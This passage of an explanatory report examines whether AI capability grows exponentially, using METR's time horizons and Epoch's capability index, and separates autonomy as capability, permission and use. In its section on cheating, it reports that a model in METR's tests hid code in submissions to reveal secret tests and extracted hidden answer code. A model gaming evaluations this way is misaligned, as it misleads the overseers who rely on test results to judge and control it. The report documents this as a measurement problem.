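# Is AI progress exponential, and how fast could AI systems become more autonomous?

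## What the question asks: exponential growth and autonomy

Many people who follow AI call its progress exponential. The careful ones mean that, on some measure of ability, the best systems keep doubling their result at regular intervals. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that times expert programmers on a set of software tasks and then tests which of those tasks AI systems can finish. The length of task that the systems could manage, which METR calls the time horizon, at first doubled roughly every seven months. By April 2026, when The Indian Express carried a New York Times article about METR's chart, it was doubling every three to four months.

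Claims that AI progress is exponential usually come with a prediction about autonomy, which is how much work an AI system does without a person directing or checking it. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential continued, "which is not certain". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) took him to mean machines that build things autonomously and without stopping.

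Anyone with enough measurements can check whether AI progress is exponential. But that isn't enough to predict how fast AI systems will become more autonomous, because how much a system does alone depends partly on the system and partly on how much people let it do.

### Four kinds of growth

The table shows how a quantity that is 1 today and reaches 2 in six months changes over three years under four different rules.

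| Months from the start | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 10 | 29 | 96 | 415 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 50 | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 7 | 12 | 20 | 28 |

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, keeps getting longer. If the quantity takes six months to grow from 1 to 2, it takes a year to grow from 2 to 4 and two years to grow from 4 to 8.

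A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every period. Its doubling time is therefore constant, here six months, and tells us how fast it grows. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often mistakenly use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Savings at 2 percent interest, for example, grow exponentially but take about 35 years to double.

Under superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The row in the table follows a rule from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a much-discussed estimate of when AI systems will outperform the best human programmers. In its superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the first takes six months, the second 5.4 and the third about 4.9. The infinite series adds up to 60 months (6 divided by 0.1), which means the quantity would pass every finite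 number within five years. Nothing real does this, so such a rule can only hold for a limited time. Some milder superexponential curves stay finite at every date.

A single drop in the doubling time doesn't make growth superexponential. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four and then stays at four, growth is exponential both before and after the change, and the five-year forecast is much lower than if the doubling time keeps falling.

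Logistic growth looks exponential early on, then levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. Its doubling time lengthens, slowly at first. In the table, the quantity takes nearly eight months to grow from 8 to 16, and after it passes 25, half the ceiling, it never doubles again. Growth also reaches its inflection point there, where the gain per month stops rising and begins to fall.

In the twelve-month column, the three curved rows show 4, 4.3 and 3.8, which almost any measurement error would make impossible to tell apart. Two years later they show 64, 415 and 28, so people can agree on nearly every data point so far and still expect very different futures.

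### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model.

"Agent" is harder to define, because the field has never agreed on a meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes models that direct their own process and tool use. In this report, an agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and takes many steps towards a goal.

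### What a system can do, may do and does

The word "autonomy" can refer to capability, permission or use. Capability is what a system can finish unaided. Permission is what its developer, its user or the law allows it to do unsupervised. Use is how people actually run it. A single product can score very differently on each. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a good example because the company has published figures on it.

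METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model of late 2025, could succeed 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Permissions look much tighter than capability. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, though users can turn approvals off. In actual use, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median stretch of uninterrupted work at around 45 seconds, with only about one stretch in a thousand running longer than a little over 40 minutes. New users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

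Comparing METR's five hours with Anthropic's 45 minutes doesn't show how much ability is going unused, because the two figures measure different things, as Anthropic points out. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the clock time the machine takes. If an agent took 20 minutes to do a job that would take a person five hours, the usage data would record 20 minutes.

Anthropic nonetheless concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may well be right. But a 50 percent success rate also means that half the attempts fail, which is a good reason to keep watching, and failures in METR's tests have no real-world consequences, unlike failures in actual use. Some of the overhang could exist because users have noticed this and limit models' autonomy accordingly.

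### A scale of autonomy: five roles for the user

Researchers have published several scales for grading autonomy. A useful one is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) of the University of Washington. They define autonomy as how far the developer designed an agent to run without its user, and they grade it by the role left to that user. To show how the levels differ, they imagine one agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level. Each time, the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

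At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the project and does most of the work, while the agent helps on demand. The agent might suggest search queries when the user opens a browser, summarise a report at the press of a key, or complete a line of code. Feng and colleagues, whose placements all date from June 2025, put Microsoft Copilot at this level.

At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises the reports while the user handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can immediately take over its share of the work. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, is at this level despite its name.

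At Level 3, the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks the user for advice, such as which literature to examine more closely or whether the references seem reliable. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but cannot take control directly. Google's Gemini Deep Research is an example.

At Level 4, the user is an *approver*. The agent contacts the user only when something blocks it or before it takes a consequential step. For example, it asks for a database password or for approval of a report format it has already picked. Otherwise it chooses the datasets and runs the analysis on its own. Feng and colleagues place Devin, a programming agent from Cognition, at this level.

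At level 5 the user is an *observer*. The user submits a request, and the system returns a finished report with code and figures. While it works, the user can only read the activity logs and hit an emergency off switch. The examples are research systems: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which attempts whole research projects.

Since the imaginary agent has the same abilities at all five levels, the scale mostly measures how much the agent is permitted to do on its own. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, roughly the range of things an agent can act on. An agent that does sums all day unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy and very little agency.

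The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels unchanged. It places them in a long history of similar scales, which goes back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and includes the levels of driving automation that carmakers use.

The scale has some weaknesses. A "user" in it can be another AI agent, so a low level doesn't guarantee that a person is paying attention. Two levels can also differ by only a single click. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money by itself once somebody presses "approve" poses much the same risks as one that never asks for approval.

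The proposed test for an agent's autonomy level starts with the agent working on tasks alone, then adds human help round by round until the agent passes some threshold. The level is based on how much help it needed. But a weak agent will need a lot of help however much freedom its developer meant it to have, so the result depends on capability, which the definition deliberately excluded.

### Three positions on the pace

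Some observers hold that progress is exponential and speeding up. In mid-2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the main measures of how much human work AI can do are rising at a "better than exponential rate", though he added that AI remains weak in many places. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. In April 2025, Lifland estimated a 45 percent chance of superexponential growth in METR's measure and Jurkovic estimated 40 percent, even before counting any help AI might give to AI research. Each also estimated a 10 percent chance of a slowdown.

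Another camp can accept all the data on METR's chart and still expect work and society to change slowly. Its best-known members are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who regard AI as a "normal technology". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes them as expecting AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products firms build on it and the spread of those products, and he sees a big gap between models and products.

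A third view is that exponential growth will flatten out unless researchers make further breakthroughs. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reach this conclusion in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by fitting an S-shaped curve to METR's data, which then ran to November 2025. They still call continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are.

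Mollick disagrees with Ge and colleagues about the shape of the curve, and more data should eventually settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor question what follows from the curve, and they could be right whatever its shape.

### Why capability and autonomy need separate answers

Usage figures from Claude Code suggest that autonomy doesn't simply follow capability, so one forecast may not do for both. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unbroken work (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, although new models came out during those months and should have produced a jump at each launch if they alone had driven the change. Anthropic suspects several causes, including growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. The fall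 more likely came from different people using the models for different jobs than from the models getting worse.

This is one company's data on one product, and nearly all of it concerns programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it, so trust could build more slowly.

The mismatch can also run the other way, because a firm can leave a mediocre agent unsupervised. For simple, well-defined chores, that may even be sensible. So even a correct forecast of when AI systems will be able to do a week's work alone doesn't establish when anyone will let them. That depends partly on the models, but also on default settings and on who pays when something breaks.

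## Choosing a measure of capability

The simplest way to follow AI progress is to watch the scores on a benchmark, but that only works for a few years at a time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) traces the scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When it came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and later OpenAI models reached 88.7 and then 90.2. Scores had little room left to rise, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. The test had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for it to distinguish between them. Researchers wrote harder tests, but nobody can say exactly how much harder they are, so the old and new scores can't be combined into a single trend line.

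Tracking a long-run trend requires a scale that remains useful after individual tests stop being informative. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are two such scales. They mostly rank models in the same order, but progress curves steeply upward on METR's scale and looks close to a straight line on the ECI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In a blog post with the same title, METR (2025) explained that it used human time because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, and because the time an expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

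METR first needs tasks of very different lengths. No existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The shortest tasks are 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The longest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks.

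METR then pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions that the AI will get. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. A single slow worker affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), and the ordinary average is two and a half. Leaving out failed attempts could make hard tasks look too short, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. But METR thinks its times are probably too long overall, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

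Next comes the model. METR connects it to tools through a program called a scaffold or harness, and gives it six attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

The time horizon is *h*. When a task is exactly that long, *t* / *h* equals 1 and *p* is one half. The other number, *k*, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The same equation is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

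log(odds) = *k* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Suppose an imaginary model makes 30 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths.

| Time a person needs | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 30 | 24 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Success rate | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |

Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success halve, so *k* is 1 and the curve passes through all five points. The curve crosses 50 percent success at one hour, which is this model's time horizon. It crosses 80 percent at 15 minutes, so a stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon from the same runs.

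Real results are less tidy, so METR finds the curve that fits them best. A 50 percent success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance of solving any particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

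### METR's results since GPT-4

The rows up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. The Opus 4.6 figure is from Timothy B. Lee's April reporting, and the Claude Mythos Preview figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
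| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | lower bound only |

METR calculates the intervals by resampling tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are wide, but not nearly wide enough to put GPT-4 level with the models of 2026. They are less useful for comparing models with similar results. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap so much that the gap between the two models could be far smaller or far larger than the table shows.

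On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, according to METR's note on the effect of its modelling assumptions. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to about 293, and the one for Opus 4.6 fell from roughly 14.5 hours to 12. The table mixes values from before and after the correction, which hardly matters for a rise from minutes to hours but would distort a comparison of the last few models.

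In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a popular contest in training a small language model quickly. On 20 November, METR published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes a new version of the time-horizon chart. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the originals. Some abilities still follow an exponential, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement.

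Horizons measured on the new tasks probably won't match the older ones exactly. When METR increased its number of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI starts with the scores that models have earned on dozens of benchmarks. It gives every model an ability, *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is then:

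score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Psychologists use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare people who have taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the method in detail for a related index that covers only mathematics.

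An example with three invented models, where every slope is 1, shows how this links tests together. Model A scores 73 percent on an easy test, so its ability is one unit above that test's difficulty. Model B scores 95 percent on the easy test, so its ability is three units above that test's difficulty. B also scores 50 percent on a hard test, so its ability equals the hard test's difficulty. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73 percent, which puts it one unit above B. Since B is two units above A, C is three units above A, even though A and C never took the same test.

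Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 142.3. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led at 166, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Another Epoch page has Astra at 167. Small differences like this are normal because new data can shift the whole fit. The leading score has risen about 40 points in three and a half years. About 16 of those points came in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, a pace of roughly 15 a year.

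A single number hides differences between subjects. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scores 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. If Epoch's collection contained more programming tests and fewer mathematics tests, their overall ranking could reverse.

### Why one measure is straight and the other exponential

Suppose the developer of the imaginary one-hour model releases three successors, each of which doubles the previous model's odds of success on every task. The first would solve two-hour tasks half the time, the second four-hour tasks, and the third eight-hour tasks. Here are three ways to report the results.

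| | Original | Successor 1 | Successor 2 | Successor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 50% | 64% | 76% | 85% |
| Ability, counted in doublings of the odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

All three rows come from the same runs, but progress appears to be slowing if you plot the top row, linear if you plot the middle row, and exponential if you plot the bottom row.

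The ECI resembles the middle row, and METR's horizon is the bottom row. In both formulas, success depends on ability minus difficulty. METR measures difficulty as the logarithm of human time, so a model's ability is the logarithm of its horizon. METR then converts that logarithm back into hours, which turns equal steps of ability into equal multiplications of time, while Epoch reports ability without converting it. To compare the two measures, Epoch takes the logarithm of METR's horizons, which turns the exponential into roughly a straight line.

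The claim that AI progress is exponential is incomplete unless it specifies a measure. For example, more measurements can support or refute the claim that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles every few months. Concluding from this trend that AI capability is growing exponentially also requires assuming that hours of human work are the right unit for capability.

A straight line on the ECI doesn't show that progress is linear, either. The index has no natural zero. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the fit would be just as good, but GPT-4 would score 25.8 and Astra 66, and capability would seem to have more than doubled. Whether each ECI point is an equal amount of progress also depends on Epoch's choice of curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit the benchmark scores about as well and space the models differently.

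Either measure can be used to tell whether progress is speeding up, provided METR's time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon's doubling time gets shorter, its logarithm rises faster, and the ECI should also rise faster if it keeps tracking that logarithm.

### Converting ECI points into doublings

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam described a rule of thumb for converting one measure into the other. Among the models that METR had tested, five ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, as Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the ECI gains about 15 points a year, the calculation is short:

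15 points a year / 5 points per doubling = 3 doublings a year

A steady climb of little more than one point a month on Epoch's index corresponds to a task horizon that doubles every four months, and so becomes eight times longer each year.

The result depends heavily on the figure of five ECI points per doubling. With six points per doubling, the horizon would grow a little under sixfold in a year, and with four it would grow more than thirteenfold. Four is plausible because METR's January estimates put the 50% horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 almost six doublings apart, and the models' ECI scores differ by 24 points, which is slightly more than four points per doubling.

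People have started to use this kind of conversion for models beyond the range of METR's chart. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's in-house version of the index. Todd estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that a relationship found among weaker models also holds among stronger ones. This is hardest to check for the strongest models, where people most want to use the conversion. Naam thinks these charts badly overstate what models can do in real jobs.

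### The dispute over human time

Soon after METR's chart first appeared, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, objected to its vertical axis, which rates each task by the time an expert needs. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praised the care that went into the tasks but called this premise flawed. One of his examples is a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. Its specification runs to 3,000 words, and METR's experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to write the program. Some of that time presumably went on reading and typing, which a model does almost instantly, so a task can be long for a person without being equally hard for a machine. METR responds that human time predicts success well across the tasks as a whole, even if it misleads on some of them.

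Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the people METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" and thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. A different group would have produced different times, but if they had taken twice as long on every task, every horizon would have doubled and the doubling time would have stayed the same. Naam mentions estimates that a specialist in the relevant field can be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Dividing every horizon by ten would set the curve back by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the pace above. The slope would change only if the specialists' speed advantage varied with task length.

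*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite complaint, that a fixed 50% standard is unfair to the models because people fail at long tasks too. The essay proposes measuring the task length at which a model's success curve crosses that of people. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. Comparing models with people is sensible, but when the two curves run nearly parallel, a tiny error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. Once a model beats people at every length, there is no crossing point. A doubling time of 1.9 months from this method is therefore much weaker evidence of fast progress than the same number would be on METR's measure.

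Measuring capability in hours also produces strange comparisons between models. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released three months later, had a horizon of about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. People need much more time as problems get harder for them. Someone who finishes an easy crossword in ten minutes might spend ten hours on a very hard one, but we wouldn't say that a person who can solve both is sixty times as good as a person who can solve only the easy one.

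That argument is stronger against hours as a unit of intelligence than as a unit of work. Employers pay for work by the hour, and the length of job that someone could hand to an agent is close to what we need to know to forecast autonomy. METR's horizon is therefore the better starting point for such a forecast, even though its tasks are tidier than most jobs.

### Running out of hard tasks

In the invented example, the third successor's eight-hour horizon came from extending the curve beyond the longest tasks, which took people only four hours and of which it solved two thirds. METR now has the same problem. Its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of them, so the data barely limit how high its horizon could be. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate of 14 and a half hours to eight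 or 20.

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch together below 100 percent. When METR's does, the confidence interval widens greatly, and the central estimate can keep climbing. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A flat or steep stretch above that point therefore wouldn't show that progress had stopped or sped up.

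The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR measured times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 rely on estimates. The previous version had only 14 such tasks, but six of them had measured times. If experts overestimate how long these tasks take, the newest models will look more capable than they are.

Timing more people would help, but it's expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

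AI systems have approached the maximum score on other hard tests even faster. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set in September 2026, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

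ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules the player has to work out. The best models scored about half a percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 percent with a neutral harness and 99.9 percent with special software that rival developers can't access, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The lower score is better for comparing companies.

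### When a model cheats

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

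Depending on how METR treated these runs, the model's 50% horizon came out at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

It isn't obvious how to score runs in which a model cheats. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may just have found a quicker way. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them can make the model look too good if it cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest. All three methods also depend on METR detecting the cheating, and METR believes that the wording of its prompts can affect how often models try to cheat.

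At three doublings a year, the gap between 11 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. The two higher figures are also far above METR's 16-hour limit, so they would be unreliable even if the model had never cheated.

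## Testing whether the trend is exponential

Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. To test for it, researchers fit a straight line to the measurements and check whether some other curve would predict better. METR's measurements lie close to a straight line, but its slope depends heavily on which years are included.

### Fitting a doubling time

METR uses only the models that had the longest time horizon when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the points. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per day, so 1 divided by the slope is the doubling time in days.

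We can calculate a doubling time from two models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. But OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 in November 2023, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes. If we start from that version, almost the same increase took only 749 days, or 116 days per doubling.

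A regression uses all the models in between, so no single model matters this much, but the choice of starting year still matters. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods, on both its original tasks and the expanded set. The table includes 95% confidence intervals where METR published them. The last column projects a five-hour horizon two years ahead, using each period's doubling time on the expanded set.

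| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Five hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 66 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold | 240 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | about 1,500 hours |

The slowest trend leads to jobs of less than two working weeks, and the fastest to jobs of about nine months.

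The fall from 196 days to 131 and then 89 could reflect either a continuing acceleration or a single change of pace around the start of 2024, because the periods overlap. The 89-day figure also rests on the fewest models, and METR published no confidence interval for it. Starting the fit in 2024 because the chart gets steeper there biases the estimate toward faster growth.

### Other choices that move the result

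The new tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because they lowered METR's estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend.

The choice of models matters too. METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others, so the 2019 figure in the "new tasks" column still uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR also switched testing software. On the old tasks, the switch cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes, although METR found no systematic pattern across tasks.

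All this makes it hard to detect a change of pace while it is happening. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not by much. Five months later, measurements on METR's new tasks gave a doubling time of 89 days for 2024 and 2025 together.

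Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast in case the faster recent pace was the true trend. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

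But Opus 4.6 alone is poor evidence for a faster trend. Starting from METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.5, a 196-day doubling time predicts a horizon of about 6.3 hours for Opus 4.6, and an 89-day doubling time predicts 8.6 hours. METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours includes both. Lee therefore warned that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. Claude Mythos Preview is a little more informative. When METR tested it in March, the two trends predicted roughly 7.5 and 12.5 hours, and METR's estimate was at least 16 hours.

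Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly near four months. Anthropic gave that figure in June, and Newsroom America gives it for METR's chart before the November update. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a check that doesn't depend on METR's nearly exhausted tasks. Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, those rates give doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months.

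### A statistical reanalysis of METR's data

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible formula:

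log(odds of success) = *a* − *b* × *f*(log *t*)

Here *a* is the model's ability, *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *b* sets how sharply success falls with difficulty. METR's version uses log *t* instead of *f*(log *t*). The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can have any shape as long as it never decreases, and it is the same for every model. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty and allows similar tasks to be hard for the same models.

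The function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI model, a 30-minute task in METR's collection is barely harder than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

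To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the formulas on about four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both new formulas beat a slightly improved form of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals, but the old and new formulas nearly agree for the strongest models.

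The exponential trend still holds. METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so its method doesn't build the trend in, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge it. They also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduce METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well even where its figures in minutes are wrong. That also makes it unlikely that the faster growth since 2024 is an illusion caused by models crossing the flat stretch.

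Treating equal multiplications as equal gains is less well supported, as are conclusions about longer tasks. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and *f* could be flat or steep again beyond that. Repeated attempts also add less information than independent attempts would. Every attempt had the same result for 83 percent of model-task pairs, compared with about 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent.

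### Epoch's test for a break in the trend

In April 2026, Epoch AI directly tested whether AI progress had sped up. It used four measures, including METR's time horizons, which it put on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a straight line means exponential growth at a constant rate.

| Measure | Forecasts start from | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Yes |
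| METR's 50% time horizon | January 2024 | Yes |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| Index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | January 2025 | No |

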